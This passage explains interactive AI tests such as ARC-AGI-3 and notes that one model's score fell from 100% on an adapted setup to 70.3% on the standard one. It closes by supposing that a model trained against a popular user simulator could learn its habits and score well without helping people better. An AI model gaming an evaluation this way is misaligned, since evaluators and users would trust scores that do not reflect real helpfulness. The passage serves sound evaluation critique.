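Some interactive tests don't involve a user. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions, where it has to work out the rules by trying things. Each action changes what the model sees next, so memorising answers wouldn't be enough. When the test launched in March 2026, people could solve every environment and leading models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3*.

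By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100%. ARC Prize verified the result, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). That run used a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models, but on the standard setup the same model scored 70.3%. The software around a model can change its score by almost 30 points, so evaluators need to report the setup with the score.

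In eight months, the test went from nearly impossible to solved, at least on the adapted setup. User simulators could have the same problem. If a company trains its model against a popular simulator, the model may learn that simulator's habits and score well without getting better at helping people.
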